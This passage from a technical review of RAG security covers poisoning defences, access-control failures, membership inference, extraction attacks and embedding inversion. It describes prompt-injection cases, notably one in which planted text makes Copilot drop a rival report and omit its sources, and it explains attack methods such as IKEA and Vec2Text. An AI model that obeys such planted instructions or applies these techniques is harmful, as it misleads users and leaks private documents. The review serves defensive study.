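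The large gap between these four and the 42 of 64 attack papers that start with planted content may partly reflect how the papers were classified and selected. Xu and colleagues place each paper by the first point at which its main attack or control acts. The 42 therefore include planted instructions and planted refusals as well as false statements, and many of the 33 defences that act at or after the search are meant for the same planted documents. The literature search also required a term for RAG and a term for security in the title or abstract, so work on approval procedures and signed documents, which are older than RAG, would rarely qualify. Expert selection cut 552 eligible papers to 132, so the counts also depend on the experts' judgement.

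The count does support the view that researchers mostly try to catch false documents late. Mu and colleagues found a similar imbalance using different categories. Data poisoning made up 28.4% of the RAG security literature they surveyed, and defence frameworks made up 14.9%.

### Filtering what the search returns

A filter at the search stage drops candidates that seem wrong. Zou and colleagues tried the two simplest versions. A perplexity check could not flag the planted texts without also flagging a large share of genuine ones, probably because a planted text from the black-box attack is an ordinary question followed by fluent prose from GPT-4. Removing exact duplicates did not change the attack's success rate, because the five texts planted for each question were all worded differently.

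More elaborate filters compare the candidate texts with each other. Xu and colleagues describe TrustRAG, which clusters them, and GRADA, which looks for texts with weak connections to the rest. *RevPRAG* (2024) inspects the answering model's internal activations after it has processed the texts, looking for signs of a poisoned answer. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model doesn't have.

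These methods rely on false texts being odd, isolated or few. That is true of the meaningless strings of 2023 and the optimised blocker documents, but not of five fluent emails that agree with each other about a bank account. In that case the genuine email is the outlier, and a filter that keeps the texts that agree would discard it. Xu and colleagues see this mismatch across the field and recommend using provenance, behaviour across many questions or a text's causal influence on the answer.

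### Answering from each chunk separately

RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang and colleagues propose, limits how much any one false text can affect the final answer, without trying to recognise which texts are false. The model answers the question several times, each time from a different chunk or small group of chunks, so a false chunk can corrupt only one of these answers. The software then combines them.

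The simplest way to combine answers is to take a vote, which suits questions with a fixed set of options. Suppose the assistant retrieves five ranked chunks about parental leave and answers the question separately from each one. One chunk comes from an old page that still lists 12 weeks.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (weeks) | 16 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

An attacker who plants k′ chunks pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so the top 5 − k′ genuine chunks keep their votes. If the winning answer leads by more than k′ among those votes, no planted text can change the result.

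| Planted chunks (k′) | Safe votes for 16 | Safe votes for 12 | Lead | Worst outcome | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 16 wins by 3 to 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 wins by 3 to 2 | No |

The first row is a proof, which is rare among defences for language models. It holds for any wording of the planted chunk, including a hidden instruction, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The second row shows that the defence has little margin, and that an outdated page left in the store makes the attack easier.

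Free text is harder to count, because "16 weeks" and "sixteen weeks of leave" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each chunk's separate answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps the keywords that occur often enough and asks the model to answer from those alone. For short answers, the threshold is the smaller of 3 and 0.2n, where n is the number of chunks that gave an answer. With n = 10, a keyword must appear in two answers, so one false chunk cannot introduce a new keyword by itself. With n = 5, the threshold drops to one, and a keyword from a single false chunk is kept. Another version runs the model on each chunk separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so a single chunk has limited weight there too.

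Xiang and colleagues certified these methods against one planted passage among ten. On multiple-choice questions, 69% to 71% of the answers were provably correct whatever the passage contained. The share was 31% to 38% for short answers about the news and 26% to 36% for Natural Questions. Ordinary RAG offers no such guarantee for any question. Actual attacks succeeded much less often than the proofs allow. With Mistral, the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate on the news questions fell from 80% to 15% against the keyword version and to 11% against the version that adds probabilities.

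The defence had moderate drawbacks. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same in most tests of short answers, with one drop of seven percentage points, and fell somewhat more for longer texts. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The evaluation used 100 questions from each set, or 50 for long texts, and left out questions that require combining facts from several passages. For example, answering an employee who asks how her parental leave affects her holiday allowance may require two policy pages, and a method that processes them in separate groups would have difficulty combining them.

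The guarantee depends on useful genuine passages outnumbering false ones, as Xiang and colleagues state. When five of the ten passages were false, certified accuracy was zero. They designed the method for web search, where many independent sites repeat the same fact and an attacker can control only a few of the top results. The company's store has neither property. If a single policy page gives the leave entitlement, one planted document produces a tie and two win the vote. Nothing stops the fraudster from sending ten emails about the new bank account, so the limit on k′ has to come from the company's controls on what the search may use.

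## Permissions when documents are split, embedded and summarised

Any rule about what a search may use depends on a working authorisation filter. In the examples so far the filter has worked, so only purchasing clerks could search the supplier emails. But a filter needs to know who may read each chunk, and that information reaches the document store only if somebody writes software to carry it there.

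### How a document loses its access rules

The staff portal stores each personnel file in a table with the names of the employee and her manager, and its query compares both names with that of the logged-in user. The assistant's acquisition program instead signs in with a service account that can read every policy page, personnel file and email, because it could not index them otherwise. The personnel system checks that account's permissions and releases the text. Later steps do not consult the personnel system again unless a developer adds a check.

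Access rules can also be lost when documents are split into chunks. A six-page appraisal might become ten chunks, and each needs its own copy of the label listing who may read it. The label must be stored in a separate field because an embedding represents only meaning. *OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide from the cloud-security company Wiz, warns that standard chatbot interfaces do not pass permissions to the layer that stores the embeddings. Some documents also need more than one label. If a policy page has a confidential annex, a single label for the whole page will either expose the annex or hide the policy.

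Labels also go out of date. Suppose a manager changes departments and the index refreshes its labels once a week. The personnel system blocks her access to her old team's appraisals the same day, but the assistant may keep answering from them for up to a week. Deleted documents can linger in the same way. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a "phantom document" that still altered Microsoft 365 Copilot's answers after it was deleted, and a related weakness in which caching during retrieval leaks secret data.

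A firm that sells assistants to many companies may keep all its customers' chunks in one index, with a customer label on each. A single query that doesn't filter by that label can show one customer's contracts to another. Separate indexes remove this risk and work well for a modest number of customers with fixed boundaries. They are impractical for personnel files, because nearly every employee is allowed to read a different set. A company with 500 employees would need about 500 indexes, each with its own copy of the policy pages.

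*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) notes that label filters, separate indexes and gateways outside the database all need authorisation information at the moment of retrieval. Some newer designs reduce that need by building the policy into the embeddings. They might, for instance, rotate the embeddings under each policy by a different secret rotation R. Rotating two lists together leaves the angle between them unchanged:

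cos(Rq, Rd) = cos(q, d)

A question under the right policy therefore finds the same chunks as before, while a question under another policy usually scores close to zero against them. Top-k selection still returns the k highest-scoring chunks, however low their scores, so the software also needs a minimum score or an explicit check. Anyone who copies the index can still see which chunks under the same policy resemble each other, because the rotation also preserves the angles between chunks.

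An ordinary search page could also have an indexing account with unrestricted access, a missing permission label, an outdated copy or a query that doesn't filter by customer. RAG makes these misconfigurations more likely because it moves documents out of the systems that enforced their access rules.

### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the labels are correct and an employee asks, "Who covers people's work during parental leave?" These are the ten chunks nearest to her question in the whole store:

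| Rank | Chunk | Cosine | May she read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personnel note on Anna's leave | 0.91 | No |
| 2 | Personnel note on Omar's leave | 0.89 | No |
| 3 | Policy page on covering absences | 0.87 | Yes |
| 4 | Appraisal of a temporary replacement | 0.85 | No |
| 5 | Personnel note on Tom's leave | 0.84 | No |
| 6 | Policy page on parental leave | 0.80 | Yes |
| 7 | Policy page on handing over work | 0.77 | Yes |
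| 8 | Appraisal that mentions extra duties | 0.75 | No |
| 9 | Policy page on temporary contracts | 0.72 | Yes |
| 10 | Policy page on returning to work | 0.70 | Yes |

With k = 5, a filter that runs after the search receives ranks 1 to 5, drops four and passes on only the page at rank 3. A filter that runs before the search removes the forbidden chunks, so the search returns ranks 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Recall here means the share of the five best permitted chunks that reach the model. To compare how much computation the two filters require, assume the store has 100,000 chunks, she may read 2,000 of them, and the search compares her question with every eligible chunk.

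| | Filter after, fetching five | Filter after, fetching ten | Filter before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks that reach the model | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recall | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Comparisons of embeddings | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Permission checks | 5 | 10 | One lookup of stored labels |

Filtering chunks by permission before or after the search keeps forbidden chunks from the model. But filtering after the search can lead to a poor answer, because it may leave the model with so little text that it fills the gaps from its training.

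Fetching extra chunks fixes this only if the developer guesses correctly how many are needed. If permitted chunks make up a share p of the store and are spread evenly through the ranking, the search must fetch about k/p chunks to find k permitted ones. Here that is 5/0.02 = 250. Ten were enough for this employee because the policy pages happened to rank high for her question. If she had asked about dismissals, hundreds of personnel notes might have ranked above the chunks she was permitted to see.

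Speed is harder to predict in a real store, where the search is usually approximate. In a common design, the index links each chunk to its close neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question. When the employee may read only 2% of the chunks, most of those neighbours are forbidden. Passing through them takes time, but skipping them can make permitted chunks unreachable. For a set as small as 2,000, it may work better to ignore the links and compare every permitted chunk with the question directly.

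The one advantage of late filtering is that it can use fresher information. Software can check five documents against the personnel system while the employee waits, but not 100,000. A careful developer therefore filters by stored labels before the search, then runs a live check on the few chunks the search returns. The live check would catch the manager who changed departments last week.

The number of results can reveal that restricted documents exist. If the assistant lists its sources and filters them by permission only after the search, the employee may see one source where she normally sees five, and can infer that four documents she may not read match her question closely. In a simple form of membership inference, she could then ask about a named colleague and a disciplinary hearing, and compare the number of sources with the number for other names. Filtering before the search fills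 all five places with documents she may read, so the count no longer varies with the hidden ones. Smaller signals can remain, because the response time may depend on how many forbidden chunks the search passed through, and BM25 may calculate how rare a word is from the whole store, including forbidden documents.

OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications ranks sensitive information disclosure second and includes vector and embedding weaknesses among its ten categories, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In its guide to the list, Wiz advises developers to attach role labels to documents so that the search can filter them by role before ranking. The example supports this advice, both for recall and because of what the gap reveals, as long as someone keeps the labels current.

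### Two prototypes in medicine

Researchers at Tampere University have built one prototype of each kind. *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Tackman and colleagues, 2025) describes the one that filters after the search. It retrieves documents, looks each one up in a permissions database and gives the model only those the user may read. Xu and colleagues list it as AC-RAG and use it as their example of fine-grained authorisation.

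The test used 40 patient profiles generated by GPT-4, with one group of users who could read all of them and another who could read three. When a restricted user asked for the symptoms of two patients, the assistant gave those of the patient she had access to and withheld the other's. Chen and colleagues report that answers to further random questions also matched the user's permissions, but they don't say how many questions they asked. The prototype's refusals can still reveal information. When a restricted user asks for Lisa Nguyen's treatment plan, the assistant says that it has no access and suggests asking "user1", who does, so an attacker learns which account to steal. If the assistant answers differently for a name with no file, the refusal also confirms that Nguyen is a patient.

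The second prototype, which Chen and Taipalus (2026) describe in *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering*, filters its data before searching it. The data consists of 16,412 medical questions and answers, each labelled with a kind of information, such as "symptoms" or "treatment". A language model works out which kinds the user wants, and a separate database lists the kinds that the user's role may see. The search covers only kinds that appear in both. This division of work is sensible because a mistake by the model can wrongly narrow the search but can't grant access that the database withholds.

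On 500 questions, filtering raised the precision of the retrieved text from 0.89 to 0.95 and the correctness of the answers from 0.49 to 0.56. Most of that gain probably comes from the subject labels, since a question about symptoms brings up only passages about symptoms. The result therefore doesn't show that access control improves answers in general.

The paper's written policy lets only doctors see symptoms, yet in one of its examples a patient asks about the symptoms of leukaemia and receives an answer marked as allowed. Either the policy or the example is wrong. The mistake is harmless here because the text is general medical information, but it shows that a filter can work exactly as configured and still break the written rule. The roles are also too coarse for the company, because they control which kinds of information a user may see, whereas the personnel rule depends on whose file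 it is.

### A second search that skips the filter

Some systems add a knowledge graph, a network of the people, companies and products that the documents mention. The software first finds chunks by their embeddings, then looks up the names in those chunks and follows the graph to other chunks that mention them. This helps when the answer to a question is spread over several documents, but the second retrieval step needs its own permission check.

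Suppose a purchasing clerk asks about a supplier's late deliveries. The first search finds an email she is allowed to read. The graph links the email to the supplier, and the supplier to a disciplinary note, which she is not allowed to read, about an employee who accepted the supplier's gifts. If only the first search applies the authorisation filter, the note enters the prompt. In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) measured how often this happens after dividing each of three collections among several tenants (groups whose data the system should keep apart).

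| Collection | Size | Queries that brought unauthorised items into the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Invented company records | 1,000 documents, four tenants | 95% |
| Emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company | 50,000 emails, five departments | 69.5% |
| Annual reports to the US securities regulator | 887 sections, four business sectors | 8.5% |

Search by embeddings alone, with its filter in place, retrieved no unauthorised items from any collection. With the graph added, the average query on the invented records retrieved between 16 and 19 unauthorised items, out of about 110 items in all. Ordinary questions produced this result without an attacker planting anything, because different tenants' documents mentioned the same suppliers, systems and people.

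The 95% is partly due to the design, since Thornton wrote 15 shared names into the invented records. The Enron figure is better evidence of what happens with natural text. The annual reports show that the rate can be far lower when documents have few names in common, although these reports are public, so the boundaries between sectors are artificial. Thornton also counted only what entered the prompt and did not measure what the model then disclosed. The work is a single-author preprint.

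Permissions get lost at the names in the graph. A chunk inherits its document's permission label, but a supplier's name may come from dozens of documents with different permitted readers, so systems that use these graphs usually leave the name unlabelled. In the experiments, every unauthorised chunk was two steps away, from a chunk to a name and then from that name to another chunk. Stopping after one step would prevent the leak, but then the graph would never lead to another document.

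Checking permissions at every step worked better, reducing the rate to zero on all three collections with negligible delay. It also stopped the attack variants in which an attacker had planted 10 to 20 chunks to create useful links, and it still worked when up to 5% of the labels were wrong. However, the system must assign the labels itself, because an uploader who can choose the label can get around the check.

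The count of zero leaks may slightly overstate the protection. When the graph passes a name to the model, it includes up to three of that name's relations to others. Thornton's measure treats names as neutral and does not count them as leaks, but a relation between a supplier and an employee could come from a document that the clerk is not allowed to read. Permissions are harder to set for relations than for documents.

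### What a correct filter lets through

Even if the company has fixed all of this, and every search returns only chunks that the asking employee has the right to read, many of those rights are probably mistakes. Someone may have shared a salary spreadsheet with all staff in 2019 because it was the quickest way to send it to one colleague. The file stayed private in practice because nobody knew its name or had a reason to open its folder. An employee who asks the assistant what people in purchasing earn doesn't need to know the file's name or location. The search finds the spreadsheet by its meaning, and the filter lets it through because the employee has permission to read it.

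The fault lies in the spreadsheet's permissions, because a conventional search page would also show it to someone who typed the right words. The assistant makes that discovery more likely. Before launching it, the company could have testers sign in as an ordinary employee, ask about pay, illness, dismissals and takeovers, and correct any permissions that the answers show to be wrong. This is tedious and finds only what the testers think to ask about, but it starts with the material that would do the most harm if exposed.

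Other answers disclose something that no single document contains. Suppose a clerk who earns $42,000 in a team of three is allowed to read a budget that puts the team's total pay at $150,000 and an old job advertisement that offered her junior colleague $38,000. The third member, her manager, must then earn $70,000. Each document is harmless by itself, and the clerk could have done the subtraction without help. But an assistant that finds the documents and does the arithmetic reveals such facts to people who would never have looked for them.

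*ARBITER* (2025) raises this possibility, warning that generative systems may create information above a user's clearance as well as expose it. Xu and colleagues use the term "mosaic disclosure" for sensitive facts assembled over a series of questions. Checking each answer separately can't catch this if the clerk asks for the budget on Monday and the advertisement on Thursday. SEAL-Tag, a defence in their survey, therefore tracks the evidence used across a sequence of questions.

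Organising documents as a graph can make linked facts easier to extract. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested targeted extraction of such facts from the Enron emails. One graph-based system leaked 74% of the relationships it was tested on, whereas plain RAG leaked a negligible share. On healthcare records, using a graph did not increase targeted leaks to a similar degree. Emails contain many names and links, so the difference may depend on how easily a collection breaks down into these.

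### The reader's rights and the writer's text

The filter also checks who may read a chunk but not who wrote it, which is how the fraudster's email could reach the purchasing clerk.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues use an invented company to show how an employee could exploit this. Alice writes a sales report showing growth and recommending expansion. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, writes a false report of falling sales that announces a closure. Eve shares her report with Bob, the executive who makes the decision, and Bob asks Copilot how sales are going.

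The false report was not enough on its own, because Copilot described both reports, named their authors and linked to each, which gave Bob good reason to be suspicious. (The answer printed in the paper combines Eve's falling percentages with Alice's revenue figures, which may be Copilot's mistake or the paper's.) When Eve added a sentence claiming that her document took precedence over the others, Copilot stopped mentioning Alice's report. Another added instruction made Copilot leave out its sources, which removed Bob's easiest way of checking the answer.

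Eve never had permission to read, change or run any of Bob's other documents. Bob had the right to read both reports, so a perfect authorisation filter would have passed both. As with the fraudster's email, the harm came from putting both texts in the same prompt.

These tests date from 2024, and Microsoft has had two years to change Copilot, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond today. But the gap they exposed in the filter doesn't depend on the version. Mu and colleagues also conclude in their review that checking the user's identity before retrieval cannot stop a low-classification document from carrying hostile instructions. They recommend supervising the whole process, including the writing of the answer. Source labels are a simpler addition and can keep supplier emails away from questions about payment.

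### An old fault or a new kind of policy?

Nearly all of these problems could be described as broken access control in a system that includes a language model. Thornton describes the graph leak this way, as a confused deputy. One check in the right place removed every leak measured. The same reasoning applies to missing labels, stale copies and shared indexes, all of which a developer can catch with ordinary access tests. A company should run those tests before buying a sophisticated privacy product.

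That view is less convincing for answers that draw on several documents. Suppose a director asks how many people in her division will be on leave in August. The answer is in the personnel files, most of which she is not allowed to read because other managers supervise those employees. The company would want to give her the number without the names, but a filter that either allows or blocks each file cannot express that policy. Xu and colleagues allow for such cases by defining protected knowledge as knowledge that may support an answer but must not be revealed beyond what a policy permits.

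Security has used this kind of policy for longer than document search has. Statistical offices have long published totals from confidential records, and they know that a total for a one-person department reveals that person's record. The company could borrow their methods by using ordinary code to count the people on leave, withhold totals for very small groups, and otherwise give the model only the total.

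Much prose cannot be reduced to a count, but it can be sanitised. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) sanitises the retrieved text before the answering model reads it. The paper points out that most existing approaches overlook the danger of exposing access-controlled text to the answering model. A few instruct the model not to disclose the text, but prompt injection can defeat that instruction. With SD-RAG, a user can't get the answering model to reveal a name it never received, although the sanitising step can still miss something.

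Stored summaries need a policy too. If the assistant summarises several documents and saves the result for later searches, the safe rule is that a person may read the summary only if she may read every document behind it:

readers(summary) = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

If people may read a summary only when they may read all of its sources, only the personnel officers can read a summary of appraisals from three teams. Adding one supplier email that only the purchasing department may read could leave nobody able to read the summary. Relaxing the rule means somebody has to judge what each summary gives away. Systems that track labels through every such combination exist, but RoyChowdhury and colleagues say the overhead of managing the labels has kept them out of practical use. The company can avoid most of that work by not storing summaries and having the assistant write each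 one afresh from chunks that the person asking may read.

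## Recovering private documents from answers and embeddings

An authorisation filter treats permission to get an answer from a document as permission to read it. Some companies build assistants for people who may have the answers but may not read the documents. Suppose a company lets suppliers ask a version of its assistant about payment terms and delivery rules. The assistant answers from the company's signed contracts, which also contain prices that other suppliers should not see. The filter lets the contracts through because the answers depend on them. A supplier can then learn about the contracts from the answers, and a thief who copies the index can learn about them from the embeddings.

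### Guessing whether a document is in the store

Membership inference means using an assistant's answers to work out whether a particular document is in its document store. For example, a supplier might have a rival's draft contract with a company and want to know whether the company signed it. The supplier already has the text, so the only secret is whether the contract is in the store.

Arzanipour and colleagues define it as a game. A challenger flips a fair coin and picks a document from inside the store on heads, or from outside it on tails. The adversary sees the document, questions the system and guesses which way the coin fell. The leak is the adversary's advantage over chance:

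advantage = |P(correct guess) − ½|

Suppose the supplier guesses "in the store" for 60% of the documents that are in it and for 10% of those that are not. If half the documents are in the store, the chance of a correct guess is ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.75, so the advantage over random guessing is 0.25. Perfect guessing would give an advantage of 0.5. Arzanipour and colleagues call a system private if the advantage is negligible for every adversary with realistic computing power.

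A retrieval-augmented system's answers reveal whether a document is in its store because, as Mu and colleagues explain, the system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when the relevant document is there. Early attacks exploited this clumsily, for example by asking the model outright whether a passage was in its context.

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced the Interrogation Attack, which uses ordinary questions. One language model reads the target document and writes a short description, which helps the search find it, and 30 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without it. A second model, also given the document, supplies the correct answers. The attacker then puts the questions to the RAG system and calculates a score:

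S = (correct answers − λ × "don't know" answers) / number of questions

The penalty λ is included because "don't know" is a stronger sign than a wrong answer that the document is absent. With λ = 0.5, a system that answers 27 of 30 questions correctly and says "don't know" twice scores 0.87. One that answers 12 correctly and says "don't know" 12 times scores 0.20. The attacker sets the cut-off between such scores using similar documents known to be outside the store.

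Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of scientific and medical documents and four small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The attack scored a stored document higher than an absent one in 92.7% to 99.5% of random pairs. Testing each document cost less than two cents. Lakera, a commercial detector, flagged 5% of the attack's questions, compared with 97% for an earlier attack that asked the system to fill in missing words.

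In a harder test that allowed a false-alarm rate of only 1%, the attack found between 26% and 91% of stored documents, depending on the model and collection. If a competitor tested 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the store, the attack would correctly identify 26 to 91 documents and wrongly flag 99 others. The supplier who has one draft and good reason to think the company signed it can put more trust in a positive result.

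The attack also confuses similar documents. If most of the company's contracts share the same standard clauses, the assistant can answer questions about an unsigned draft from a signed contract with another party. Documents of two or three lines may not contain enough for 30 distinct questions, but an attacker may not need that many. The attack already separated stored from absent documents better than earlier attacks with five questions, and a later paper is titled *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026).

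### Getting the text through the answers

An attacker can prompt a retrieval-augmented system to reveal text from its stored documents. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, tested this with two-part prompts. The first part steered the search towards a topic, and the second told the model to repeat the text it had retrieved. They sent 250 such prompts to a system that stored 500,000 Enron emails and used GPT-3.5 to write the answers. In 116 cases, the answer copied at least 20 consecutive tokens from an email. In all, the answers closely resembled 208 emails, about 0.04% of the store.

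*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024) reported successful attacks on 25 custom GPTs, chatbots that people had built on OpenAI's platform with their own instructions and files. These attacks are now mostly obsolete because one filter can detect requests to repeat the context and another can block answers that copy long passages.

*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents IKEA, a method that avoids both filters by asking questions an interested customer might ask. IKEA starts from the store's general topic, such as healthcare, and generates a varied set of keywords. It turns one keyword into a natural question and saves the answer. It then looks for keywords fairly close in meaning to that answer, since these probably still concern something in the store. Of these, it picks the one furthest in meaning from the last question, to reach documents it has not yet seen.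 When the answers start to repeat or the system refuses, IKEA starts again from a different keyword and avoids any similar to those that failed.

The paper says that IKEA extracts over 91% of text chunks, but this figure is the number of different chunks retrieved divided by the number of places available in the search results, not by the number of chunks in the store. With 256 questions and four chunks per question, there are only 1,024 places. The table converts the results for Llama 3.1 8B into shares of each store. It assumes four chunks per question throughout, the number Wang and colleagues give for one of their experiments.

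| Collection | Chunks in the store | Share of places filled by new chunks | Chunks reached | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon facts | 1,270 | 61% | 625 | 49% |
| Legal contracts | 14,000 | 58% | 594 | 4.2% |
| Harry Potter questions | 26,000 | 67% | 686 | 2.6% |
| Medical dialogues | 112,000 | 87% | 891 | 0.8% |
| Open-domain questions | 5,330,000 | 65% | 666 | 0.01% |

Results with DeepSeek-v3, a much larger model, were similar on the three collections where both were tested. Even these shares overstate the loss, because they count every chunk retrieved for a question the system answered, even if the answer did not reveal the chunk's contents. On the medical dialogues, the overlap in wording between an answer and its closest source averaged 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker mostly gets paraphrases, which do not reproduce the documents verbatim but can reveal facts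 such as a rival's price just as well.

Wang and colleagues worry mainly about piracy, since a good collection can cost millions of dollars to build. They used 512 questions to build a copy of the Pokémon system. With the input filters on, the copy answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while copies made with two earlier attacks got none right. The original scored 92% to 94% in a separate test, so the abstract's claim that the copy performs close to the original seems overstated.

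The attacker also has to work out which parts of an answer came from the store and which the model already knew. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* does this by comparing the system's answers with those of an ordinary model. It reports over 90% extraction accuracy when the store covers a single field.

### From an embedding back to a sentence

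Attackers can try to recover private text from a stolen embedding, although some people think an embedding hides the text because it looks like a meaningless list of numbers. *ctELM* (2026), a paper on embeddings of clinical trials, cites 2020 work by Song and Raghunathan on extracting private information from embeddings. Morris and colleagues built on that research in 2023 with Vec2Text, a method that trains two models. The first guesses the text from the stolen embedding. The attacker embeds that guess and compares the result with the target embedding. The second model then rewrites the guess to bring its embedding closer to the target, and the process repeats.

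Suppose a thief has the embedding (4, 0, 3) of a note from a personnel file. The guesses might develop like this:

| Guess | Its embedding | Cosine with the stolen embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Omar is taking leave | (4, 3, 0) | 0.64 |
| Omar is on sick leave | (4, 2, 2) | 0.90 |
| Omar's sick leave ends in May | (4, 0, 3) | 1.00 |

If an embedding had only three numbers, many unrelated sentences would share it, but far fewer sentences fit an embedding of realistic length. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a study that set out to reproduce Vec2Text, identifies Vec2Text's repeated corrections as its advance over methods that tried to recover the text in one step.

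*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapted Vec2Text to commercial embedding models. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, apart from capital letters and white space. The texts were 60 to 80 characters long, or about 15 to 20 tokens. These rates do not carry over to whole chunks, because a typical chunk is about ten times as long but is represented by the same number of values. The rates also come from one version of one attack, so a lower score for another embedding model may mean only that this attack suits it less well.

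The original method needs a great many examples of texts with their embeddings. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two successors that need less. ALGEN, from 2025, uses a text generator that the attacker has trained on public data with a different embedding model. A small leaked sample is then enough to learn a matrix W that translates the stolen embeddings:

e(attacker's model) ≈ W × e(company's model)

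Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no leaked sample and no training. A language model proposes sentences, the attacker embeds them with both the company's embedding model and their own, and the software improves its translation between the two as it goes. The attacker must be able to send text to the company's model, but if the company rents a commercial one, anyone who knows which model it is can rent it too.

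Embeddings are therefore not anonymised data. Even when a thief can't reconstruct the original text, they can learn about a named person by embedding the sentence "Omar is on sick leave" and looking for a close match among the stolen embeddings. The company should restrict access to embeddings as strictly as access to the text they came from.

A RAG system has to give the model text, so developers often store each chunk beside its embedding. An attacker who copies such an index gets the text without having to invert the embeddings. Inversion matters when embeddings are sent or stored without the text, for instance in an outside search service, a log or a cache.

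### A database dump and a trained model compared

An attacker who copies a whole database gets everything in it at once, word for word. Recall of training data is at the other extreme, since an attacker may recover most of a famous novel or nothing at all. The three leaks fall between these extremes.

| Leak | Access the attacker needs | How exact the result is | Does deleting the document end the exposure? |
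|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Permission to ask questions, and usually the document itself | Yes or no, with errors | Yes, for later questions |
| Extraction through answers | Permission to ask questions | Some copied passages, mostly paraphrase | Yes, for later questions |
| Embedding inversion | Stolen embeddings, plus use of the embedding model or a leaked sample | Short texts often exact, longer ones less so | No, the thief keeps the embeddings |
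| Database dump | Read access to the database | Exact and complete | No, the thief keeps the copy |
| Recall of training data | Permission to question the model | From nothing to near-exact passages | No, the model has to be retrained or replaced |

For the first two rows, deletion has to include the chunks, their embeddings and any cached answers, and it can't undo what an attacker has already learned.

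Adding a retrieval store also changes the last row of the table. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model whose training data included the Enron emails. They sent it 5,000 prompts designed to extract contact details, first without retrieval and then with different stores attached.

| Store | Contact details from training data | Contact details from the store |
|---|---|---|
| None | 306 | None |
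| Wikipedia text | 7 | 0 |
| Medical dialogues | 18 | 3 |
| Emails from the W3C, a web standards body | 42 | 151 |

Retrieval greatly reduced how much training data the model leaked, but when the retrieval store held contact details, the model leaked those instead. Part of the reduction may come from the longer prompt, because adding 50 tokens of random noise cut the number of leaks from 306 to 103. Noise does not explain the whole effect, however. In another test, the model was given the openings of 1,000 training texts and reconstructed 213 without retrieval, 211 with noise and 33 to 70 with a store attached.

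GPT-Neo is tiny by current standards, so the numbers won't apply to a modern assistant. The direction of the effect makes sense, though, because a model given relevant text needs to rely less on what it memorized in training. The company is still worse off, because retrieval puts its own contracts at risk while protecting training data that came mostly from other people.

### What limits and checks cost

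The easiest defence is to tell the model not to reproduce its sources, which Arzanipour and colleagues describe as only marginally effective. Zeng and colleagues had a model summarise the relevant parts of each retrieved document before the answering model read it. This roughly halved the leakage when the attacker wanted anything from the store, but did little when the attacker wanted specific information, because the summary keeps whatever is relevant to the question. On the Enron emails, it even increased the number of personal details that leaked.

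Limiting the number of questions per account slows down wholesale copying without making the answers worse. At 20 questions a day, IKEA's 256 questions would take 13 days, or three days with five accounts. The limit hardly affects a search for one fact, such as membership inference, whose 30 questions would take two days. A limit that low would also stop some suppliers with honest questions.

Checks on questions and answers stop the crude attacks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a combination of input filters completely blocked three earlier methods but had almost no effect on the IKEA attack. On the Pokémon collection, these filters lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 94% to 92% and the similarity of free-text answers to the correct ones from 0.67 to 0.57. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that examined whole sequences of questions caught all the earlier attacks but only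 3% of IKEA attacks.

Wang and colleagues found one defence that worked. Replacing a tenth of the retrieved candidates with irrelevant documents cut IKEA's efficiency from 61% to 13%, but it also reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice questions to zero, making the defence impractical. It is odd that such a small change eliminated accuracy entirely, and the cause may be how they implemented the defence more than the idea itself.

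Embeddings need their own protection. Encrypting the stored index does not affect the answers, but it protects only against someone who steals a disk or a backup, because an ordinary search has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them. Rotating the embeddings with a secret matrix does not affect the answers either, but ALGEN learns a matrix from leaked texts and their embeddings, so an attacker with a sample of these may be able to recover the rotation.

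Adding stronger random noise to an embedding makes the original sentence harder to reconstruct but can make the embedding less useful (*TextCrafter*, 2025). *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains a model to remove the noise before inverting the embedding, so a developer who tests noise only against the original Vec2Text may overestimate the protection.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy takes a different approach, by limiting how much any one document can affect what the system does. Let M be the system, with some randomness built in, and let X and X′ be two stores that differ in one document. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

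P[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

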